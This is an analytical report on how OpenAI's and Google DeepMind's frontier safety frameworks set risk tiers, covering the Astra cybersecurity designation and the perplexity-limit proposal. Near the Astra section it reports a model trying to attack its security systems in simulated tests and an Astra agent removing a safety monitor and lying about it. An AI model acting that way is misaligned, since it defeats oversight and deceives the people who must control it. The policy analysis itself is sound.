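| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Secure the model; guard against misuse before external release | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help |
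| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Secure the model; guard against misuse before external release; guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
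| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Secure the model | Fully automates AI research |

In all three categories, if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not written that standard in 2025, and expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and two weeks later it placed its Astra model at Critical for cybersecurity.

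OpenAI wrote in the change log that it removed Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's announcement, says that it simplified the scale to two thresholds that correspond to specific commitments.

The reason is accurate for the line between Low and Medium, which never determined whether OpenAI could release a model. Taken literally, it is not quite right, because the release rule did name Medium as the highest score allowed. But OpenAI could replace "Medium or below" with "below High" without changing the rule.

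OpenAI said in 2023 that its graded scale was meant to help it see threats growing, but the change log does not mention this purpose. As a partial substitute, version 2 has OpenAI start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before it formally decides that the model has crossed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review on a web forum, still found the Beta better here, because OpenAI suggested in the Beta that it would forecast new abilities and prepare for them, and version 2 hardly mentions forecasting.

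### The change of categories

Version 2 names two tiers, and the Beta named four. Everything below High is now a single unnamed tier, so each category has two boundaries, both with consequences. Each Beta category also had two boundaries with consequences, but the total number of such boundaries across all categories fell from eight to six because OpenAI changed its categories in the same document.

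| Change | Boundaries in all | Boundaries with a consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Beta framework | 12 | 8 |
| Line between Low and Medium removed in four categories | 8 | 8 |
| Persuasion removed | 6 | 6 |
| CBRN narrowed to biology and chemistry | 6 | 6 |
| Model autonomy replaced by AI self-improvement | 6 | 6 |

The only thresholds with consequences that OpenAI removed were those for persuasion. In the Beta, a model reached High if its content was as persuasive as someone who could change opinion nationwide, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI argued in version 2 that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

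An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune thought the change reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than a weapons attack (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, strongly disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He argued that society could not cope with a model at the old Critical tier even with planning, and that people under the model's influence might no longer want to stop it. His argument is stronger for the Critical tier than for the milder influence that OpenAI had seen so far. GPT-4o scored higher in persuasion than in any other category, but was still only borderline Medium.

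OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of research categories, which it studies without applying the High and Critical thresholds. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material is hard to obtain, and that nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. Mowshowitz accepted this change.

Mowshowitz was much less happy with how OpenAI split up model autonomy. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category but made long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction) and autonomous replication (the ability to survive and spread) research categories. The company said it did not yet understand these threats well enough to track them. Mowshowitz replied that autonomy was emerging rapidly and cited a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models were close to replicating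 themselves. Under the Beta, a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild was at Critical, and OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before developing it further. Under version 2, that ability alone crosses no threshold, so the change loosened the framework.

### New definitions under old names

OpenAI also moved the boundaries it kept, which the four counts don't show. In biology, it dropped two conditions. The Beta placed a model at High if it let an expert develop even a weak new threat, because OpenAI regarded this as an early sign of catastrophic threats. In version 2, a new threat counts only if it is highly dangerous, and it then places the model at Critical. The Beta also placed a model at Critical if it let anyone create a known threat. Version 2 places that model at High, so OpenAI would have to add safeguards before releasing it but could continue developing it.

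Mowshowitz considered the new biological thresholds stronger and their definitions more sensible. The definitions are clearer because they name a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. But judging by the wording alone, a model now has to do more to reach either tier.

The cybersecurity definition of Critical, by contrast, became easier to meet. A model used to reach Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which is almost impossible. Version 2 replaces "all software projects" with many well-defended critical systems, and OpenAI described Astra's abilities in similar terms.

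OpenAI raised the Critical threshold for AI research. Under the Beta, a model could reach Critical by doing AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to train models with half the computing power. Version 2 requires either a superhuman research agent or, as a later sign, several months of progress in which moving from one generation of models to the next takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks). Mowshowitz calculated that about three new generations would arrive before OpenAI could confirm that the second condition had been met, and more if each generation sped up work on the next. He accepted that this condition was only a backstop, but thought that by then it would be far too late to act.

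OpenAI also relaxed its requirements for models rated High in AI research. Under the Beta, it could not release a model that still scored High for autonomy after mitigation. For High self-improvement, version 2 lists protection against theft as the specific safeguard. OpenAI must still follow the general rule about minimising severe harm before release, but Mowshowitz reads the document as allowing it to offer such a model to the public once the model is secure.

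### Were Low and Medium useful to outsiders?

Mowshowitz regretted the loss of the lower tiers because they had helped him think about how dangerous different models were. He had treated the four tiers as a numerical scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical). He rated the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo at 2.1 for cybersecurity, a tentative 1.7 for CBRN, 1.5 for persuasion and 1.8 for autonomy. The tiers also prompted people to ask how dangerous Medium really was, and they gave everyone a clear chart.

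He conceded that one could call Low and Medium non-functional, because every model OpenAI made would be at least Low, everyone had agreed that the company could release Medium models, and by 2025 any decent model would be at least Medium.

With two levels, the ratings give readers less information. GPT-4o's scorecard showed that OpenAI's testers had found little danger outside persuasion. The *o3 and o4-mini system card*, which covers the first models released under version 2, reports that neither model reached High in any of the three categories. Those ratings alone don't show whether o3 was closer to High in biology than GPT-4o had been. The card still describes OpenAI's tests, so a specialist can follow the trend, but only by working it out from tests that change over time.

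The objection is weaker if Mowshowitz is right to concede that every new model is at Medium, because the Low and Medium levels then no longer distinguish one new model from another. Readers who wanted to see a model approach High would have needed finer levels within Medium, which the Beta never had.

In May 2026 OpenAI gave the band below High a name again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, has three numbered tiers. For cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical. Tier 1 for CBRN runs from models that offer little more than a search engine to models that give experts minor help, so it roughly combines the old Low and Medium. The framework therefore has one more named tier than version 2 but the same two boundaries in these categories. It also lists harmful manipulation as a risk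 again, but OpenAI has not set tiers for it and still thinks monitoring after release may suit it better than testing before. The framework does not replace version 2, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Did OpenAI previously refuse to release anything above Medium?

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", but would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. The old limit applied to a model's score after mitigation, while the new "High" describes a model's abilities before any safeguards, so the comparison does not by itself show that OpenAI lifted a ban.

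The Beta already allowed OpenAI to release a model that scored High without protections, as long as protections lowered its score to Medium. It noted that restricting access to trusted parties might be enough to do this. The *GPT-4o System Card* repeated the rule in 2024, saying that OpenAI would not deploy a model above the High threshold until mitigations lowered its score. Fortune's sentence is accurate if "presented" refers to the risk that remained after mitigation, but many readers will have taken it to mean the model's risk before mitigation.

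Mowshowitz called the new rule "not a functional change", because OpenAI responded to High risk with safeguards in both versions. He also called it a rather large retreat. The Beta did not say how the company would bring a model down to Medium, so one could hope that it would have to remove the dangerous ability from the model. In version 2, OpenAI instead listed refusals, monitoring and limits on access as examples of safeguards that could justify a release. He took this to mean that the company thinks these safeguards will probably be adequate, although OpenAI added that many of the techniques need further research.

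Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, but the clause is narrower. It allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires in a category if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

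The Beta had no such exception, so the clause loosened the framework. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that the race to the bottom was speeding up. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the clause because a company that has promised to announce a reduction in its safeguards may find it easier to admit one. Its author did not, however, trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards ahead of a rival's. The clause's effect depends largely on whether OpenAI would otherwise have kept its safeguards or lowered them quietly.

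### From a Medium score to "sufficiently minimize"

Under the Beta, OpenAI was to judge a model's protections by repeating its capability tests with those protections in place. For example, an unprotected model might be rated High because it could guide a biology undergraduate through making a known pathogen. OpenAI would train the model to refuse such requests, run the tests again, and release it if its answers were no more useful than Medium allowed.

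OpenAI called this approach flawed in the change log for version 2. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that safeguards usually work when a tester asks a dangerous question directly, but users can get around them with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the model's refusals. The Beta told testers to look for the worst known case in the protected model too, but a low score was still weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

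Under version 2, when a model reaches High, OpenAI lists the plausible ways its release could lead to severe harm, chooses safeguards against each, and decides how to measure whether they work. The company may argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. Its evidence might include the results of expert testers' attacks, the results of public jailbreak bounties, or the time it takes to block a new jailbreak. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

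This should produce better evidence, but the standard it must meet is vaguer. In the CBRN category, a Medium score meant that the protected model could help experts create known threats but could not help people with only basic training do so. Version 2 has no comparable description of an acceptable result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that sufficiently minimising a risk would be enough at any level of danger, so that requirement does not specify how safe a model must be.

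The new test could be stricter or more lenient than the old one, depending on the model. A model that refuses direct questions but answers them after a simple jailbreak might have scored Medium before, and should fail under version 2. A model that occasionally helps a novice would have scored High if testers had noticed, but could now pass if monitors reliably stop the person in time. The Safety Advisory Group must also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose, which gives OpenAI a reason to accept a risk it might otherwise have rejected.

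Version 2 is clearly stricter about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue harmful aims of their own. The Beta had one sentence about them, and it applied only at Critical. OpenAI now requires safeguards against such behaviour when it uses a model with High cyber capability at large scale internally.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under both versions. The Safety Advisory Group advises but cannot block a decision, although the board can reverse one. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that this lets the chief executive decide who carries out the evaluations, what resources they have and whether they happen at all. The 2025 version leaves more to the leadership's judgement because it no longer describes a score that limits what they may release.

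OpenAI also weakened its written commitment to outside checks. In the Beta, it promised that qualified independent auditors would examine its scorecard results and mitigations. In version 2, it promises outside testing only when it decides that a release warrants it and such testing is available. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new wording "weaker but more honest", arguing that OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise. Without regular audits, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own reports to judge whether a model that "sufficiently" minimises risk is safer than one that would have scored Medium.

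## What happened when OpenAI's models reached the two remaining levels?

OpenAI first treated a model as High three months after version 2 took effect, and it placed one at Critical, the top of its scale, fourteen months later. It had not yet published the safeguard standard that version 2 called for at Critical. The company has since announced a rewrite of the framework and proposed that AI developers agree on a different kind of limit, based partly on how well a model predicts text.

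### From High to Critical

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice make a weapon. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution.

Version 2 doesn't mention treating a model as High without finding that it is. When the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results, it can decide that a model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for more research. But Version 2 also says that OpenAI regards any test result as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use, which is a reason for caution when a result is close. Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 on similar grounds two months before ChatGPT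 agent was released, though its policy required the precaution and OpenAI's did not.

| Date | Model | Category | OpenAI's decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | Treated as High | Precaution |
| August 7, 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Could not rule out Critical | Preliminary tests |
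| September 1, 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Designated Critical | Finding that it met the threshold |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the August decision the day after the company made it. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI gave Astra that classification 25 days later.

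For the September decision, OpenAI combined automated tests with expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

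The expert-led tests are the stronger evidence, because the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws and ExploitBench uses known ones. The threshold also requires a model to succeed against "many" critical systems, and an outsider can't tell from a few examples how many OpenAI tested. But OpenAI seems unlikely to have overstated the finding, since it led to delays and limits on who could use the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said in 2025 that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded "extremely high", but OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months.

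### The unwritten Critical standard

Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it had specified a standard for the safeguards, and that requirement now applied to Astra. OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but had not done so. When it announced that Astra was Critical, it still linked to the April 2025 version. An appendix to that version gives several pages of example safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI had left the Critical standard for later.

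OpenAI came closest to setting a standard in its September announcement, which gave two aims for the safeguards on a model like Astra. They must robustly prevent malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems, or from carrying out whole attacks on well-defended targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own, during development as well as after release. OpenAI did not say how well the safeguards must meet either aim. It promised more detail in Astra's system card, but a system card reports on one model and does not set rules for later ones.

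Development slowed but did not stop. On August 7 OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and let other work continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run of this kind, then restarted it on August 28, four days before designating Astra Critical.

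It is hard to say whether this satisfied version 2. The duty to halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, and the framework does not require it to publish them. OpenAI said it had put new safety and security requirements in place before it restarted the large run, so it may have settled on a standard internally. But a company writes a framework in advance so that other people can check whether it keeps to it, and here they had no written standard to check against.

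OpenAI claimed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", which is the same test that a High model must pass. It supported the claim with two main comparisons:

- In a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.
- In a simulation with very hard tasks, the models had the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

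The first result means roughly one jailbreak request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, leaving the other safeguards to stop it. These included classifiers and stricter treatment of accounts OpenAI considered risky. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to offer them later to people defending computer systems. Under version 2, the company sets a pass mark for each safeguard, but it gave none in the announcement, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% was enough.

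The second result is encouraging, but a model may behave differently outside a simulation. In October, according to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it.

### No tier above Critical

All four counts for OpenAI's framework stayed the same when Astra crossed the threshold. Cybersecurity still has two named tiers and two boundaries, both with consequences. But OpenAI's strongest models have now crossed both boundaries, so the scale no longer distinguishes between them. A successor that could break into ten times as many systems as Astra would also be Critical. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical only in cybersecurity, so its models had not crossed both boundaries in biology or AI self-improvement.

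OpenAI must still test every frontier model it plans to release, including a more capable successor, and the Safety Advisory Group must consider the model's capability when it judges the safeguards. But the framework has no further threshold at which OpenAI has decided in advance to require more. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse existing ones. Reuse is reasonable for models of similar ability, but version 2 does not specify how much stronger a Critical model can become before the old safeguards are no longer enough.

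OpenAI soon had to make a release decision that its tiers could not help with. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped the release of Astra's successor in September because the new model did worse in safety tests. Both models were presumably Critical in cybersecurity, but they behaved differently, and OpenAI's capability tiers do not grade behavior.

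Anthropic's first policy required the company to define the next level in advance so that it would not run out of tiers, whereas OpenAI had said only that it expected to update its framework. The European Code of Practice requires a tier that the model has not yet reached, and the top tier for cyberattacks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* closely matches Critical, so OpenAI appears to need a fourth tier. Google DeepMind added its new tier at the lower end in 2026.

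### The promised rewrite

In its August 18 post, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current Preparedness Framework. It said it would "evolve" the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security together, from training to release, and to better reflect what future models can do. The post gave no date for the change and did not say how many tiers the revised framework would have.

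Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the rules because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of its framework by the end of November 2026, so the framework still has two named tiers. On November 18, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a long account of its safeguards, which are divided into three stages. The stages are research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

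These stages depend on where OpenAI is using a model and who has access to it, so they are not new risk tiers. A weak model and a Critical one can be at the same stage, and a model can move from the first stage to the third without becoming more capable.

### Pachocki's proposal

On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits that would not depend on a list of dangers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that most methods used to build modern AI draw on a single process, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. Later training and clever prompting bring out abilities that come from pretraining, so he thinks the best way to follow progress in AI is to measure how well models predict.

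The measure is perplexity. A tester gives the model a text it did not see in training and records the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*, the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0, and one that gave each 50% would score about 0.69.

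OpenAI published scores for models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on parts of its own code that it had kept out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The third column of the table converts each score into the average probability (geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

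| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki stressed that it would have been hard to predict which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is a weakness of capability thresholds, since a company has to think of a dangerous ability before it can set a threshold for it. A limit on perplexity would apply even if nobody had thought of the danger.

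He proposed that developers agree on a first limit and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define that condition in advance, for example as having a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) notes that he did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is his guess about where new abilities will appear, not a proposed limit.

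Pachocki also warned that AI could help produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring would improve. OpenAI's scores had already begun to fall more quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would need almost three years to go from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one.

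### Weaknesses of perplexity as a limit

Pachocki listed four weaknesses himself, and Mint's *Explained* quotes them:

- Developers use different test texts and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
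- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of any text is unpredictable, so a model can't reach 0, and as models approach the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will mean larger gains in ability.

The third weakness is the most serious for a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that time, probably including ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. Cybersecurity fits Pachocki's argument better. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in that generation.

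In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. He compared the scores of reasoning models that anyone can download on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would hold for closed models, especially since a limit would push companies to put more effort into everything except pretraining.

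Comparing companies may be an easier problem to solve. OpenAI's scores come from its own private code, so other developers can't repeat the test unless OpenAI shares that code. Developers could instead agree on a common text, but they would all have to keep it out of their training data. Mowshowitz also reports doubts about comparisons between OpenAI's own models. The company changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible. He would still like every developer to publish its scores, even if readers could at first compare only models from the same company.

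Perplexity has units, so anyone can calculate the distance between two perplexity limits, unlike the distance between High and Critical. But if small reductions in perplexity near its unknown floor bring large gains in ability, each step between evenly spaced limits would allow a larger increase in danger than the one before.

### Altman and Brockman's version

On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, expanded the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can still monitor their models.

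In the post, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it alongside other evaluations. OpenAI does not say what the other evaluations are, how many thresholds there should be, or what score would mark the first. In a message quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and said the details would matter a lot. One missing detail is how to compare a model with people, since a perplexity score describes only the model.

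A series of perplexity limits would put the whole model on one scale, which Anthropic stopped doing in 2024 and OpenAI's framework has never done. Known dangers such as biological weapons still require safeguards matched to specific abilities, so perplexity limits would be more useful as an addition to the existing categories than as a replacement. Altman and Brockman do not mention the Preparedness Framework in their post or say whether a model could be Critical in cybersecurity and still be below the first limit.

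## How does Google DeepMind set levels in each domain, and why did it add an earlier one in 2026?

Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that develops the Gemini models, has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. It sets Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) separately in each domain and gives a model no overall risk level, so a model can reach one CCL while falling far short of the rest. In April 2026, a year after OpenAI removed its lower levels, Google DeepMind added two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for less extreme harm. One was new, and the other was an existing threshold with a new name and firmer duties. All four versions have had seven named thresholds in total.

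### Separate thresholds and separate security levels

Google DeepMind sets a CCL by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determining the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. Version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had seven CCLs in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (ML R&D).

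Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the analysis for cybersecurity. The company studied at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into phases, such as reconnaissance, delivery and exploitation. One or two experts per case estimated the cost of each phase, and the company estimated how much of it AI could automate. For example, if reconnaissance made up 30% of an attack's cost and a model could do half of that work, the attack would become 15% cheaper. Google DeepMind did not attempt such estimates for ML R&D because there is no historical data on the dangers, so it set those CCLs by overall judgement.

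The critical capability levels (CCLs) within a domain do not always form a scale. In version 1.0, "Cyber autonomy level 1" meant fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and "Cyber enablement level 1" meant helping an amateur carry out a sophisticated and severe attack. A model could do either without the other, so neither level ranked above the other. The two ML R&D levels did form a scale, from a large speed-up of research to full automation. Google DeepMind expected to add higher levels in several domains, but every CCL in the 2026 version is still a "level 1".

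Security has its own scale. Version 1.0 had five levels of protection against theft of a model's weights and four levels of safeguards for released models, but did not match either set to the CCLs. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), from February 2025, adopted RAND's security levels and recommended one for each misuse CCL. Weapons and cyberattacks called for Level 2, accelerating AI research for Level 3, and automating it for Level 4, so a "level 1" capability can require Level 4 security.

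At the same time, the company dropped the scale for release safeguards and applied one process to every misuse CCL. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that all critical capabilities warrant the more thorough process, which version 1.0 had reserved for its upper deployment levels.

### Seven thresholds in every version

The table counts the named thresholds in each domain.

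| Domain | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 CCL | None | None | None |
| Biosecurity, widened to CBRN in 2.0 | 2 CCLs | 1 CCL | 1 CCL | 1 CCL, 1 TCL |
| Cybersecurity | 2 CCLs | 2 CCLs | 1 CCL | 1 CCL |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | 1 CCL | 1 CCL |
| ML R&D | 2 CCLs | 2 CCLs | 2 CCLs | 2 CCLs |
| Misalignment, merged with ML R&D in 3.1 | None | 2 CCLs | 2 CCLs | 1 TCL |
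| **Total** | **7 CCLs** | **7 CCLs** | **7 CCLs** | **5 CCLs, 2 TCLs** |
| **Thresholds with a consequence** | **7** | **5 or 6** | **5** | **7** |

The last row varies because of the misalignment thresholds, called instrumental reasoning levels, which concern a model's ability to work out how to get round human control. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it might respond to Level 1 by monitoring the model's written reasoning, and that it was still researching what to do at Level 2. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called both levels illustrative and attached no criteria for accepting the risk, so neither counts as having a consequence. Version 3.1 has no more thresholds than version 3.0, but two more of them change what Google DeepMind must do.

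The next table gives the changes behind these totals, with the reasons that Google DeepMind published.

| Version | Threshold | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Autonomy level 1 | Dropped | The new misalignment section covers most of the advanced risk, and misuse would not need stronger release safeguards |
| 2.0 | Bio amateur enablement | Redefined as CBRN uplift, adding chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | None specific, though version 1.0 named these as candidates |
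| 2.0 | Bio expert enablement | Dropped | None |
| 2.0 | Both cyber CCLs | Redefined in terms of attackers' costs | None specific |
| 2.0 | Both ML R&D CCLs | Renamed and redefined | None specific |
| 2.0 | Instrumental reasoning Levels 1 and 2 | Added | To prepare for models that deliberately undermine human control |
| 3.0 | Cyber autonomy | Dropped | Only a general aim of focusing on the most critical threats |
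| 3.0 | CBRN uplift and cyber uplift | Redefined in terms of expected harm | The same general aim |
| 3.0 | Both ML R&D CCLs | Renamed and redefined | The same general aim |
| 3.0 | Harmful manipulation | Added | To put the company's research on manipulation into practice |
| 3.1 | Instrumental reasoning Level 1 | Became the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | Part of merging misalignment with ML R&D |
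| 3.1 | Instrumental reasoning Level 2 | Dropped | None |
| 3.1 | CBRN uplift TCL | Added | To notice less extreme risks sooner |

Google DeepMind removed its expert threshold in biology, which had applied to models that could help someone with a PhD develop a new biological threat. This was a large change to make without an explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for new weapons, but Google DeepMind's single CBRN threshold in version 2.0 concerned a "low-resourced actor" trying to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0 extended it to actors with medium resources, who may include some of the same experts.

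Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind redefined CCLs in version 3.0 to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. In version 2.0, a model reached the cyber uplift threshold if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with using 2024 tools. In version 3.0, it has to help enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new definition is closer to the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues want companies to use, but it is harder for an outsider to dispute whether a model has met it than whether attacks have become ten times cheaper, because Google DeepMind put no number on "severe".

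Version 3.0 also dropped the numbers from the research threshold, requiring only that progress accelerate "substantially" from historical rates. The example in version 1.0 was a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress, and in version 2.0 it was AI progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used", so a model reaches this CCL only after it has sped up research. Google DeepMind can watch its own progress for early signs, and it argues that this is good evidence because it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. Even so, this threshold gives less time to prepare than one based on what a model is able to do.

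The manipulation CCL covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm. Google DeepMind labelled it exploratory because the research is new. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier.

### From an early warning to a decision

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a five-step process for managing risk.

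1. **Risk identification.** Google DeepMind decides which domains could produce significant or severe harm, and writes scenarios for each.
2. **Inherent risk assessment.** Before a new frontier model's first external release, the company runs "early warning evaluations". These test for abilities relevant to the thresholds, with extra tools and computing power to bring out what users might achieve. It repeats the full assessment for a later version if new abilities could undermine its earlier case that the risk was acceptable.
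3. **Risk mitigation.** If results pass an "alert threshold", set slightly below a CCL, staff assess how close the model is and draw up a response plan. The plan usually includes security against theft and safeguards on use, such as monitoring, checks on who the users are, and training the model to refuse.
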